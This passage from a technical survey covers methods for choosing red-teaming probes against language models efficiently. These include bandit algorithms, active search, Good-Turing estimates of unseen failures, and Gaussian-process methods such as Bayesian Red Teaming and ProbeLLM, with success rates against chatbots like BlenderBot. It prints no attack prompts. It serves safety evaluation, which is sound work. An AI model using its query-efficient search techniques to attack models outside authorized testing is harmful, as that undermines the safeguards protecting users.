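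The bound contains the square of the sum of the weights. For a batch of ten, the weights add up to about 6.5, so the bound is roughly 42 times as large as the corresponding bound for an exact routine.

Many standard approximation algorithms consist of exact steps followed by a conversion. The paper shows that the condition covers greedy selection for any monotone submodular reward, including when it is used to choose which people should start spreading a message through a social network. It also covers standard methods for placing warehouses, finding the lowest-weight set of nodes that touches every link in a network, splitting a network in two so that the links between the parts have the greatest total weight, and planning a travelling salesman's route. The routine in the three-probe problem can't meet the condition, because its regret under the same definition grows in proportion to $T$.

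A small change to a routine can also mean that the proof no longer covers it. An evaluator might improve each greedy batch by swapping probes in and out, as described earlier. If a swap removes a probe that greedy selection picked, that probe has still influenced the result, but the evaluator doesn't run it and gets no verdict on it. The greedy steps then no longer satisfy the third part of the condition. Swaps don't cause this problem for CUCB, because they never lower the batch's value under the raised estimates, so the routine keeps its α.

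### Regret averaged over possible targets

These results concern a target with fixed failure probabilities and must hold whatever those probabilities are. *Bayesian regret* is the average regret when the probabilities are assumed to be drawn from a known distribution, called the prior. *Efficient Learning in Large-Scale Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* uses this measure for Thompson sampling, and Wang and Chen note that their counterexample doesn't contradict Bayesian regret results.

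The missing inequality holds on average if the evaluator starts from the correct prior. Given the verdicts so far, the true probabilities and the drawn values then have the same distribution, so the best possible reward is the same on average under both. The routine's batch is worth at least α times the best under the draws. On average, the α-regret of a round is therefore at most the error in the value of the batch that the evaluator runs, just as with CUCB.

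An evaluator shouldn't rely too much on this average. Surpluses on some targets can cancel losses on others, and a uniform prior gives some probability to targets very similar to the three-probe one. A uniform prior also describes well-defended targets poorly. Under this prior, the chance that all 30 probes in a library have failure probabilities below 0.1 is $10^{-30}$, so performance on such a target has almost no effect on the average.

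### When exact selection matters

Recent work still treats the two methods differently. *Combinatorial Allocation Bandits with Nonlinear Arm Utility* (Shibukawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that assigns job-seekers to companies. Each extra match raises a company's satisfaction by less than the one before, and finding the best assignment is NP-hard. The paper's optimistic method allows an approximate routine with α = $1 - 1/e$, but its proof for Thompson sampling requires an exact routine and gives a regret bound that is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of job-seekers.

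The proof identifies a set of good assignments and shows that the method chooses from this set often enough. This works with an exact routine because it must return the assignment with the highest value under the draws, which is in the set with sufficient probability. An approximate routine can return an assignment that is nearly as valuable but outside the set. Shibukawa and colleagues leave this problem to future work. In their simulations with 50 job-seekers and 10 companies, the optimistic method achieved the highest satisfaction, and Thompson sampling still did much better than maximizing the number of matches. But the simulations used practical substitutes for the routines in the theorems, so they don't test the guarantees.

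A red-team evaluator needs to check that the routine returns the best batch for every set of values it might receive. With the additive count and a limit only on batch size, sorting the drawn values and taking the top $K$ always returns the best batch. Sorting still works if the batch may contain at most one probe from each attack family, because the evaluator can sort the best draws from each family. For such problems, Wang and Chen prove a regret bound of order $\ln T/\Delta$ that doesn't assume independence or include the exponential constant. Sorting also works for the at-least-one reward if the probes are independent.

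Coverage causes difficulty only when the library is too large for exact search. In that case, greedy selection has the guarantees above, but a routine such as a language model's ranking has none. An evaluator who wants to use such a routine with Thompson sampling can first simulate the combination on invented libraries, without running the target. If the average reward levels off below what the routine achieves with the true probabilities, as it does in the three-probe problem, optimistic estimates are the safer choice.

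## Finding new failures is a different goal from low regret

An evaluator with low regret ends up running the same batch in almost every round. That suits an advertiser, who earns money from every click, but a red team gains much less from recording the same failure a tenth time than from recording it once.

In the four-probe library, P1 and P2 are the best pair, with a coverage of 1.7 types per round. Running this pair for ten rounds gives a total coverage of 17 and zero regret. But there are only two types to find, and the evaluator finds an average of 1.95 of them in the first two rounds and only 0.05 more in the other eight.

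Suppose we add a probe P5 that exposes only a third type, with probability 0.1. P1 and P2 are still the best pair, so an evaluator with zero regret never runs P5.

| Plan for ten rounds | Summed coverage | Distinct types found |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 in every round | 17.0 | 2.00 |
| P5 in every round, with P1 and P2 taking turns | 9.5 | 2.65 |

The second plan has a regret of 7.5 but finds more types of failure. A bandit algorithm would also try P5 and might expose the third type, but only while checking whether P5 belongs in the best batch. After that it would rarely run P5, whether or not it had found the third type.

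### Finding, confirming and measuring

An evaluator may want to find distinct failures, confirm that a failure recurs, or measure how often it happens. To find distinct failures, the evaluator should move on from each type of failure after finding one good example.

Confirming a failure means staying near it. Huang and colleagues analyse an evaluator who has seen one failure and tries $n$ variations on the same prompt. If each variation fails independently with probability at least $p$, the chance of at least one more failure is at least

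$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$, eleven variations give a 91% chance of at least one more failure. But the theorem assumes that the variations fail at some minimum rate, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. If the first failure was a fluke and the judge flags 5% of harmless responses, eleven variations would still produce a spurious confirmation 43% of the time. If the evaluator requires two more failures instead of one, a 90% chance of confirmation at $p = 0.2$ takes 18 variations, and the chance of a spurious confirmation falls to 23%.

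Measuring failure rates calls for a third allocation, because the evaluator learns most from the probes it is least sure about. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, start from the same Beta beliefs as Thompson sampling but use them for a different purpose. They want to know how many prompts in a test set show some behaviour with a probability above a threshold. If $\gamma_j$ is the evaluator's current probability that prompt $j$ falls below the threshold, the variance of that count is

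$$\sum_j \gamma_j (1 - \gamma_j).$$

The evaluator runs whichever prompt should reduce this variance the most. With a threshold of 0.5 and uniform starting beliefs, three probes with different records would compare like this:

| Verdicts so far | Variance now | Expected reduction from one more run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 5 failures in 10 runs | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| 10 failures in 10 runs | 0.0005 | Practically zero |

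An evaluator who wants low regret does best to run the probe that always fails, but running that probe reduces the variance least. Choosing a batch to reduce the variance is easy because the variance is a sum over probes and each run affects only one term, so the evaluator can sort the probes by expected reduction and take the top $K$.

Kher and colleagues compared this rule with running every prompt equally often, averaging the results over 1,000 evaluations simulated from stored responses. The rule needed 43–44% fewer runs on two sets of agent tasks, and less than half as many on a set of pairwise comparisons between two chatbots. A version that used Thompson sampling did slightly worse than the plain rule. That makes sense, since the plain rule already chooses every run for its information and needs little extra exploration.

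The rule saved nothing on the study's one adversarial test set when the question was how many of its 100 harmful requests GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused most of the requests almost every time, and it takes many trials to confirm that a rate is above such a high threshold. Starting from a uniform belief, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the rate exceeds 0.95, but only 13 to be equally sure that it exceeds 0.8. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, the rule saved between 54% and 84% on the same requests. A red team testing a well-defended target against a strict standard faces the same difficulty as the 95% test.

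Kher and colleagues also extend the rule to comparing two systems, by running both on the prompt with the largest combined reduction. In a simulation where each system got half as many runs as there were prompts, this method picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation. An evaluator could use the method to check whether a new version of a target is safer than the old one.

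### Active search

Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, draw a similar line between *active surveying*, which estimates how common a class is, and *active search*, which collects as many members of the class as it can. In active search there is a large pool of items, a few of which are valuable. Testing an item shows whether it is valuable, and the evaluator has a fixed number of tests. The score is the number of valuable items found, and testing one again adds nothing. For a red team, the items would be single prompts and the valuable ones those that make the target fail. (The theory treats each item's label as fixed, so it leaves out the randomness of a language model's responses.)

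Active search also needs a model of the probability that each untested item is valuable, given all the results so far. The best choice for the last test is the item with the highest probability, but for earlier tests the evaluator should also consider what a result would reveal about other items.

Suppose a red team has plenty of unrelated prompts that each work with probability 0.4. It also has a large family of close variants that stand or fall together, and there is a 10% chance that they all work. An evaluator who looks one step ahead always picks an unrelated prompt, because 0.4 is more than 0.1. With $b$ tests left, that yields $0.4b$ failures on average. Trying one member of the family first yields

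$$0.1\,b + 0.9 \times 0.4\,(b-1) = 0.46\,b - 0.36,$$

because a success guarantees that all the remaining tests will succeed too. Trying the family is better whenever more than six tests remain. With 100 tests, it gives 45.6 failures on average instead of 40.

Looking two steps ahead doesn't help. With two tests, the family is worth 0.56 and the unrelated prompts 0.8, so an evaluator who always plans as if two tests remained would never try the family. Garnett and colleagues prove that, on specially constructed problems, a policy that looks further ahead can beat one that looks less far ahead by any factor. But looking all the way to the end is infeasible, because with 1,000 items and ten tests left, the search tree has about $10^{33}$ paths.

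*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) takes the remaining budget into account with little computation. Its policy chooses the next test as if the evaluator would run all the later tests in a single batch. The best such batch is the items with the highest probabilities of being valuable. With $b$ tests left, the policy therefore scores each item by its own probability of being valuable, plus the expected sum of the $b - 1$ highest probabilities after its result is known. In the example above, this gives the right rule, which is to try the family if more than six tests remain.

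The budget changed how the policy searched in an experiment on 118,678 metal alloys, about 4% of which can form a type of glass. With a budget of 100 tests, the policy found 94.5 glass-forming alloys on average. With a budget of 900, it had found 89.0 after the first 100 tests, fewer than the 90.8 found by one-step search, because it was still exploring. After all 900 tests, it had found 815, compared with 798 for one-step search.

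That is a gain of only 2%. In a larger test on drug screening, with 500 tests per search, the gains over one-step search were 5% and 8%, depending on how the chemicals were described. The policy has no guarantee either. Jiang and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time policy can always find a fixed share, however small, of what the best policy finds. Their proof constructs a problem in which the location of a large group of valuable items is encoded in a small secret set, which a polynomial-time policy has almost no chance of finding. Greedy selection for coverage had a guarantee of 63%, but in that problem the probabilities were given and the evaluator had nothing to learn from the results.

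### What larger batches cost

With per-probe feedback, regret rates depend on the budget and hardly at all on how the evaluator divides it into batches. In active search, batch size can matter far more. Jiang and colleagues construct problems in which, with a budget of $N$ tests, the best policy that tests one item at a time finds on the order of $b/\log N$ times as many valuable items as the best policy that tests batches of $b$. In these problems, a binary tree encodes the location of the valuable items, and each result reveals which branch to follow. An evaluator testing one item at a time can therefore follow the branches directly to the valuable items, while one who must choose a whole batch at once doesn't yet know which branches to follow and wastes most of the tests.

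Real problems seem much kinder. Jiang and colleagues ran ten drug-screening searches 20 times each, with 500 tests per search:

| Batch size | Rounds | Found by taking the highest probabilities | Found by the budget-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 269.8 | 295.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 268.1 | 300.8 |
| 25 | 20 | 257.0 | 288.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 240.1 | 281.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 208.2 | 263.5 |

Going from single tests to batches of 100 costs the simple rule 23% of its discoveries and the budget-aware policy 11%. With only five rounds, the budget-aware policy finds nearly as much as the simple rule does with 500. For a red team with slow human reviewers, then, a better way of choosing batches could be worth almost as much as instant verdicts. (Batches of five did slightly better than single tests. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the batches forced the policy to explore more.)

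A batch of 100 has $2^{100}$ possible sets of results, so the policy can't average over all of them. In the table, it adds items greedily and averages over 32 random sets of results. A method that takes less compute picks one item at a time, assumes a result for it and updates the model before picking the next. The choice of assumed result makes a large difference. With batches of 50, the budget-aware policy found 269 items when it assumed that none of the earlier items in the batch were valuable, and 185 when it assumed that all of them were. The pessimistic assumption lowers the model's probabilities for similar items, so the policy fills the rest of the batch with less similar ones.

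There is also a mathematical reason for the pessimistic assumption that earlier items in the batch fail. A new item adds to the chance of at least one success only in cases where all the earlier items fail. Choosing the item most likely to succeed in those cases is therefore greedy selection for the at-least-one reward, with the usual guarantee. However, this argument applies to one-step search, and in these tests one-step search with pretended failures found exactly as many items as choosing those with the highest probabilities, at every batch size.

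### Rewarding variety

Active search counts every valuable item equally, so it can still spend most of its budget on one weakness. Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, divide the valuable items into classes. If the evaluator has found $m_c$ items of class $c$, the score is

$$\sum_c f_c(m_c),$$

where each $f_c$ rises ever more slowly. Their main choice is $\ln(1 + m_c)$, which makes the first failure of a type worth 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. The evaluator can also give severe types a larger $f_c$.

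The budget-aware policy's shortcut of taking the items with the highest probabilities no longer gives the best final batch, because an item's value now depends on the classes of the others. Among the three specialists in the four-probe library, P1 and P4 are the most likely to cause a failure, but they expose the same type. Their expected score together is 0.99, compared with 1.18 for P1 and P2. Computing an expected score exactly means going through every combination of results, and with five classes a batch of 20 has about $10^{14}$ of them.

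Nguyen and Garnett replace the average with an upper limit that is easy to compute. Since $f_c$ has diminishing returns, the average of $f_c$ over possible counts is at most $f_c$ of the average count:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_c(m_c + \text{new finds})\bigr] \;\le\; f_c\Bigl(m_c + \sum_{j \in A} p_{cj}\Bigr).$$

This is Jensen's inequality. The upper limits for the two pairs above are 1.01 and 1.23, which are slightly too high but in the right order. The limit is also monotone and submodular as a function of the batch, so greedy selection finds a batch whose limit is at least 63% of the highest possible.

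The approximation is worse for rare failures. Ten probes that each expose a type with probability 0.1 have an expected count of 1, so the limit is the same as for one probe that always works. With the logarithmic score, the limit is 0.69 and the true average is 0.58. If the evaluator counted only distinct types, the limit would be 1 and the true average would be 0.65.

Nguyen and Garnett tested the policy on a search for drug-like compounds in nine target classes, again with 500 tests. The earlier budget-aware policy, which ignores classes, found 415 active compounds and had a logarithmic score of 13.8. One-step search using the logarithmic score reached 19.1, and the new policy reached 23.4. When the new policy used a square-root score instead, it still reached 21.1 on the logarithmic score, although it found only 304 active compounds. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know exactly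 how fast the value of repeats falls, as long as the policy uses a score in which it does fall.

The method has limits that matter for red-teaming. The evaluator must know the number of classes in advance, each item can belong to only one class, and the policy chooses one test at a time. No fast policy can guarantee a fixed share of the best score here either, but the proof of this requires a score that can grow without limit, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who counts only distinct types.

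### When greedy search is good enough

For distinct types, there is a good guarantee under the right conditions. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended diminishing returns from fixed batches to choices that depend on earlier results. Write $\Delta(j \mid \psi)$ for the reward that the evaluator expects to gain from running probe $j$ after seeing verdicts $\psi$. The problem is *adaptive submodular* if

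$$\Delta(j \mid \psi) \;\ge\; \Delta(j \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains all the verdicts in $\psi$ and perhaps more. In other words, further verdicts never make a probe look more valuable. Golovin and Krause prove that an evaluator who always runs the probe with the largest expected gain is then competitive with the best possible policy.

The proof for greedy batches also works here, because no policy's expected gain from $N$ runs can exceed $N$ times the largest expected gain from a single run. An evaluator who chooses $N$ runs greedily therefore gets an expected reward of at least $1 - 1/e$ times the best policy's.

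Counting distinct types with known, independent failure probabilities meets the condition. The value of running probe $j$ is the sum of $w_i p_{ij}$ over the types not yet found, which never grows as more types are found. In the library with P5, an evaluator who picks the best pair for the missing types would run P1 and P2 in the first round, and in most cases would then include P5 in the other nine. The evaluator would find about 2.6 types in expectation, close to the 2.65 in the second plan above.

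The condition also works for batches, which Yuxin Chen and Andreas Krause studied in 2013. The evaluator chooses each batch to cover as much as possible of what is still missing, then updates the list of missing types after the round. With exact search, the guarantee against the best policy with the same batch size is still 63%. If the evaluator builds each batch greedily, a round closes only $(1 - 1/e)/T$ of the shortfall, and the guarantee after $T$ rounds drops to $1 - e^{-0.632}$, or about 47%.

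The condition still holds if the evaluator doesn't know the probabilities but has independent Beta beliefs about them. If a type is still missing, every run of every probe has failed to expose it. A probe with $n$ runs and a uniform starting belief then has an expected probability of $1/(n+2)$ of exposing that type, which falls with every run. The 63% guarantee therefore applies on average over the starting beliefs.

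But the resulting policy is almost trivial, because the expected gain depends only on how often each probe has run. The evaluator always picks the least-tested probes and ignores which of them have produced failures. To do better, the evaluator needs a reason to think some probes are more promising than others, such as the link between variants of the same family in active search. But that link breaks the condition, because one success raises the expected value of every other variant from 0.1 to 1. The greedy guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to active search, or to surrogate models of failure that share information between probes.

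### Estimating what remains unseen

All these policies need a list of failure types, or at least of items, before the search starts. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2011) studies a problem without such a list, which came from the security analysis of power systems. The evaluator draws random items from several sources and wants to find as many different interesting items as possible. In red-teaming, a source would be a probe that generates a new prompt on each run, and the interesting items would be failure types.

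The useful quantity is a source's *missing mass*, the chance that its next item is interesting and new. The Good–Turing estimate of this is the number of interesting items that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of runs. It works because an item with probability $q$ appears exactly once in $n$ runs with probability $nq(1-q)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ leaves $q(1-q)^{n-1}$, the chance that the item does not appear in the first $n - 1$ runs and then appears in the next.

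Suppose an evaluator has run two generators 100 times each. The first produced 60 failures of three types, each seen many times. The second produced eight failures of six types, five of which appeared once. To keep regret low, the evaluator would keep running the first generator. The estimated missing mass is 0 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so to find new types, the evaluator would run the second and expect about one in the next 20 runs. If both generators can produce the same type, the evaluator should count only types that have appeared once in the whole evaluation.

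Bubeck and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty to this estimate and run the source with the highest total, as in CUCB. The later *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) calls the algorithm Good-UCB. It proves that after $t$ runs with $G$ sources, the number of interesting items found is at most about

$$\sqrt{G\,t \ln t}$$

below that of an ideal strategy. Its main theorem also shows that Good-UCB takes little longer than the best possible strategy to bring the missing mass down to a given level.

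The first bound is too weak for most red teams. With 30 generators and 10,000 runs, it allows a shortfall of about 1,660 failure types, ignoring constants, while the 25 by 25 grid in *Manifold of Failure* has only 625 cells. The margins are again too wide. After 100 runs, a Hoeffding margin is about 0.14, almost three times the estimate of 0.05 for the second generator. But the estimate itself is easy to compute, and the evaluator can use it to judge when a generator will produce few new failures.

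### A search for groups of failures

Huang and colleagues built ProbeLLM to find errors on ordinary tasks, and it aims at both new failures and confirmation. Its stated objective is the capped count, which gives credit for up to $m$ failures in each group. Each step of the search creates a new question, checks the target's answer against a reference, and adds the result to one of two trees. In the *Macro* tree, a language model writes questions on topics far from those already covered. In the *Micro* tree, it makes small changes to an earlier question. The search uses an upper confidence bound on the failure rate to choose a tree and a question in it to build on.

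With 100 steps on each of five benchmarks, the error rates for 12 target models ranged from 31% to 90%. The system also found more groups of failures than the benchmarks' own questions did:

| Target | Groups from benchmarks | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
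| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama, both methods put about 240 failures into groups, so the tendency of clustering algorithms to find more groups when they have more failures can't explain this difference. The Micro tree is a likelier concern. Several small changes to one question could form a tight group, so some groups may contain only near-copies of a single failure.

The reference answers are another source of error, since human reviewers judged 93.6% of them correct. A correct response will usually be marked as a failure if the reference is wrong, so for a target with an error rate of 31%, wrong references could account for up to a fifth of the recorded failures.

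On Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM's error rates were 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier system for finding weaknesses, and 35% to 46% for PAIR. Huang and colleagues present the comparison only as a reference point, because PAIR is designed to make single attacks succeed rather than find many kinds of failure.

The search doesn't directly optimise the capped count. Its confidence bounds use only the failure rate, so a question that keeps producing the same error can score as well as one that leads to new errors. Only the instructions for the Macro tree encourage variety. The regret bound also ignores the number of groups and shows only that the average failure rate approaches the best available rate. It is also unclear how much the adaptive choice between the trees contributes. The share of Macro steps varied from 27% to 82% with no clear relation to the error rate. Huang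 and colleagues take this as support for choosing adaptively, but the same pattern could appear if the split hardly matters. A comparison with a fixed split would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What the guarantees take as known

These methods differ most in what the evaluator has to know before starting:

| Method | Failure probabilities | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive greedy search | Known, or drawn from a correct prior | 63% of the best policy's distinct types, on average |
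| Budget-aware active search, with or without classes | From a model assumed to be correct | None on the number of discoveries |
| Good-UCB | Learned | Discoveries close to an ideal strategy's over a long search |
| Sequential Bayesian evaluation | Learned, from independent starting beliefs | None on the number of runs saved |
| ProbeLLM | Learned | Failure rate only |

Jiang and colleagues point out that a wrong model does more harm to a policy that plans far ahead. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example has 100 families of variants and believes that each has an independent 10% chance of working, but none does. The budget-aware policy tries one family after another as long as more than six tests remain, so it uses 94 of its 100 tests on them and finds about 2.4 failures with the last six. One-step search ignores the families and finds 40.

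The model wrongly treats the families as independent. After 20 families have turned up nothing, a sensible evaluator would doubt the 10% figure, but the model's estimate for the remaining families stays at 10%. An evaluator can guard against this by comparing the model's predictions with the verdicts as they arrive. If every family had a 10% chance of turning up a failure, 20 in a row would turn up nothing only 12% of the time, and 40 in a row only 1.5%.

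## Learning about one probe from another

CUCB, BC-UCB and Thompson sampling with Beta beliefs all estimate each probe from its own runs. If the library is larger than the budget, many probes never run, and the evaluator learns nothing about them. Even a budget several times the size of the library can be too small. *Efficient Learning in Large-Scale Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* tests this on an advertising problem built from US census records. In each round the algorithm offers an advertisement to 100 of 33,000 people, who accept with probability 0.15 if they have a high income and 0.05 if they don't. After 1,000 rounds it has made only about three offers per person. A person with a high income has a 61% chance of refusing all three, compared with 86% for anyone else. An optimistic algorithm and a Thompson sampler that treated each person separately both did poorly.

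A third algorithm used four facts about each person: age, gender, length of education, and whether they worked more than 40 hours a week. An acceptance by one person then raised its estimates for everyone with similar characteristics. Over the first 100 rounds it averaged 70% of the best possible number of acceptances, and over the first 1,000 rounds 80%. (Making offers only to people with low incomes would give 33%.)

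A red team can describe its probes in the same way, by their length, language or subject. It can also use a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

### Linear features

The advertising algorithm assumes that a probe's failure probability is a weighted sum of its features,

$$p_j = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i\, \phi_{ji},$$

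where $\phi_{ji}$ is feature $i$ of probe $j$ and the $d$ weights $\theta_i$ are unknown. The evaluator learns $d$ weights instead of $L$ separate probabilities. Each verdict changes the estimated weights, and so changes the estimates for untested probes as well. The Thompson version draws one random set of weights per round, scores every probe with it and passes the scores to the selection routine. The optimistic version adds a margin to each score, which is wide for probes whose features differ from those of the probes tested so far.

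Suppose ordinary prompts work 5% of the time, prompts spread over several messages 15%, and prompts in a foreign language 25%. A linear model then predicts 35% for foreign-language prompts spread over several messages, before the evaluator has run any. If those prompts rarely work, the prediction is too high. Testing them will also lower the estimates for prompts with only one of the two features, because the model has no term for the combination.

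For additive rewards, the paper proves that the optimistic version has regret of order $Kd\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the library, which can even be infinite. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* later improved the main term to $d\sqrt{KT}$. The rate for separate estimates is $\sqrt{KLT}$, so features give a better worst-case rate when $d^2$ is less than $L$. That requires more than 100 probes for an embedding of ten numbers, and more than about 590,000 for one of 768 numbers, a common length.

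The proof for the optimistic version requires independent outcomes and an exact selection routine, though the paper also has a variant for approximate routines. The bound for the Thompson version is an average over the prior and assumes that the prior is correct. It compares the evaluator's choices with the batch that the same routine would return given the true weights, so the routine can be approximate.

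Both proofs also assume that the true probabilities are exactly linear in the features. The paper leaves open how large the regret is if they aren't. Its advertising test suggests that imperfect features can still be very useful, since the features there were four facts about each person, which don't determine their income. But a red team's features may be much worse.

### Similarity instead of weights

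A *Gaussian process* lets the evaluator specify how similar two probes are, without assuming that the failure probability is a weighted sum. It treats the unknown scores of all probes as one joint draw from a many-dimensional bell curve, in which similar probes have strongly correlated scores. Let $k_{AB}$ be the covariance of the scores of probes A and B, $\sigma^2$ the noise in a single verdict, and $\mu$ the estimate for both probes before any runs. After one verdict $y$ on A, the estimate for B becomes

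$$\mu + \frac{k_{AB}}{k_{AA} + \sigma^2}\,(y - \mu).$$

Suppose the evaluator starts with an estimate of 0.1 for every probe, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and sets the noise variance to 0.09. It runs A once and sees a failure:

| Probe | Correlation with A | New estimate | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.38 | 0.166 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.200 |

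B's estimate has more than tripled without a single run. If A's response had been harmless, B's estimate would have fallen to 0.07.

The evaluator could fill a batch with the probes that have the highest estimates, but after one success these will mostly be near-copies of the successful probe. A *determinantal point process* is a probability distribution over batches that favours variety. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of its covariance matrix. For two probes with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the determinant is

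$$v^2 (1 - \rho^2).$$

A pair with correlation 0.1 is therefore about ten times as likely as a pair with correlation 0.95. Adding a probe to a batch multiplies the determinant by the variance that would remain in the probe's score if the evaluator knew the scores of the others. A greedy method that maximizes the determinant therefore adds, at each step, the probe whose score the evaluator could predict least well from the scores of the probes already in the batch.

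### Bayesian Red Teaming

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, put these pieces together in a method called Bayesian Red Teaming, or BRT. The judge is a classifier that gives each response a score from −1 to 1, and a positive score counts as a failure. The standard version chooses prompts from a fixed pool and runs each at most once:

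1. Run 50 random prompts.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far, using text embeddings to measure similarity.
3. Score every untested prompt by its *expected improvement*, and keep the top 200.
4. Start a batch with the highest-scoring prompt, then add nine more from the 200, each time choosing the one that gives the largest determinant.
5. Run the batch, adjust the penalty for repetitive prompts, and return to step 2.

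Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of verdicts, so the method fits it to at most 1,000 past prompts, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. Choosing 20,000 prompts from one pool of 116,000 took about three hours on a single GPU.

If $f$ is a prompt's unknown score, and $b$ is a benchmark from the prompts already run, the expected improvement is

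$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(f - b,\, 0)\bigr].$$

In most uses of this formula, $b$ is the best score so far, so the search aims for ever higher scores. Lee and colleagues count any past score above 0 as 0, so the method keeps looking for further failures after finding a bad one. But it still gives more credit to higher scores. Ignoring the penalty, suppose $b = 0$ and the model predicts a score of 0.05 for one prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and −0.2 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first has an 84% chance of being a failure and the second only 31%. Their expected improvements are 0.054 and 0.079, so the method ranks the second higher. Every failure counts equally in the results, so this choice makes sense only if the second prompt's verdict is informative enough to help later.

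The penalty uses Self-BLEU, which measures how many words and two-word phrases a prompt shares with other prompts in a set. A lower value means more varied wording. The method subtracts $\lambda$ times this overlap from each prompt's score. After every batch, it raises $\lambda$ by 1% if the Self-BLEU of the failures found so far is above a target, and lowers $\lambda$ by about 1% if it is more than one point below the target. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore takes 70 batches, or 700 runs. In the dialogue tests, Lee and colleagues set the target 0.1 points below the competing method's Self-BLEU, so the tests mainly compare how many failures each method finds at similar diversity.

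The main tests used BlenderBot, a chatbot with three billion parameters, and 20,000 runs for each of five pools. One baseline picked prompts at random. Another used the classifier to score the prompts themselves, before running any, and ran the 20,000 most offensive. A variant of BRT gave the Gaussian process the same prompt scores as an extra feature. The table shows the share of runs that produced a failure:

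| Pool | Prompts | Random | BRT | Most offensive prompts | BRT with prompt scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

BRT found between two and thirteen times as many failures as random choice. But sorting the prompts by offensiveness, which involves no learning, beat standard BRT on three of the five pools. BRT with the prompt scores added clearly beat sorting on only the first two pools, which language models had written. An evaluator who can score prompts in advance with little computation should therefore compare any learning method with sorting by those scores.

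The low rates on some pools may reflect how few failures those pools contain rather than poor choices by BRT. If 1.1% of ConvAI2's prompts produce failures, the pool contains about 1,280 such prompts. BRT found about 860 of them, or two-thirds, by running 17% of the pool.

A second version of BRT can also change up to three words of a prompt, using another Gaussian process to choose the change. Its success rate on the Bloom pool was 39.1%, compared with 12.0% for the best competing method that generated new prompts. Lee and colleagues had people check 500 of this version's ConvAI2 runs and 500 from each of two competitors. The reviewers confirmed only 58% of the failures that the classifier had flagged for BRT (131 of 224). But they judged 37% of all BRT's sampled runs to be failures, compared with about 10% for each competitor, so most of BRT's advantage is real.

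### Starting from earlier models

BRT starts every evaluation with no information about the target except the results of 50 random runs. A developer who has tested earlier models on the same prompts already has a lot of relevant evidence. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to set the prior of a Gaussian process. A prompt's initial estimate is the share of earlier models that failed on it, and two prompts have a positive covariance if the same models tended to fail on both.

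Suppose four earlier models have each answered four prompts. Models 1 and 2 failed on prompts X and Y, models 3 and 4 failed on Z, and every model passed W. X, Y and Z each start with a failure estimate of 0.5. If the new target fails on X and the noise variance is 0.1, Y's estimate rises to 0.88 and Z's falls to 0.12. The calculation doesn't use the wording of the prompts.

W's estimate stays at 0 and its variance is also 0, so the statistical model would treat even a failure on W itself as noise and leave the estimate unchanged. Starting beliefs of this kind are useless for finding a weakness that no earlier model had. ProEval can instead use text embeddings, as it does when searching for failures.

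ProEval also estimates a target's overall failure rate, by choosing the prompts that most reduce the uncertainty in the average. The order of these prompts doesn't depend on the verdicts, so the evaluator can plan all the batches in advance and lose nothing by waiting. Huang and colleagues estimated the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine test sets by running 1% of each, between 7 and 20 prompts. Averaging their results over the nine sets gives:

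| Method | Average error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Random prompts, simple average | 6.7 points |
| Text embeddings, chosen prompts | 10.6 points |
| Text embeddings tuned on earlier results, chosen prompts | 7.3 points |
| Earlier models' verdicts, random prompts | 2.7 points |
| Earlier models' verdicts, chosen prompts | 1.5 points |

Most of the improvement came from knowing how earlier models did on the same prompts. Choosing the prompts well gave a smaller gain, and using similarity of meaning alone did no better than a simple average. The results might differ for red-teaming, since four of the sets concern safety but test how the model labels content, not how it responds to attacks.

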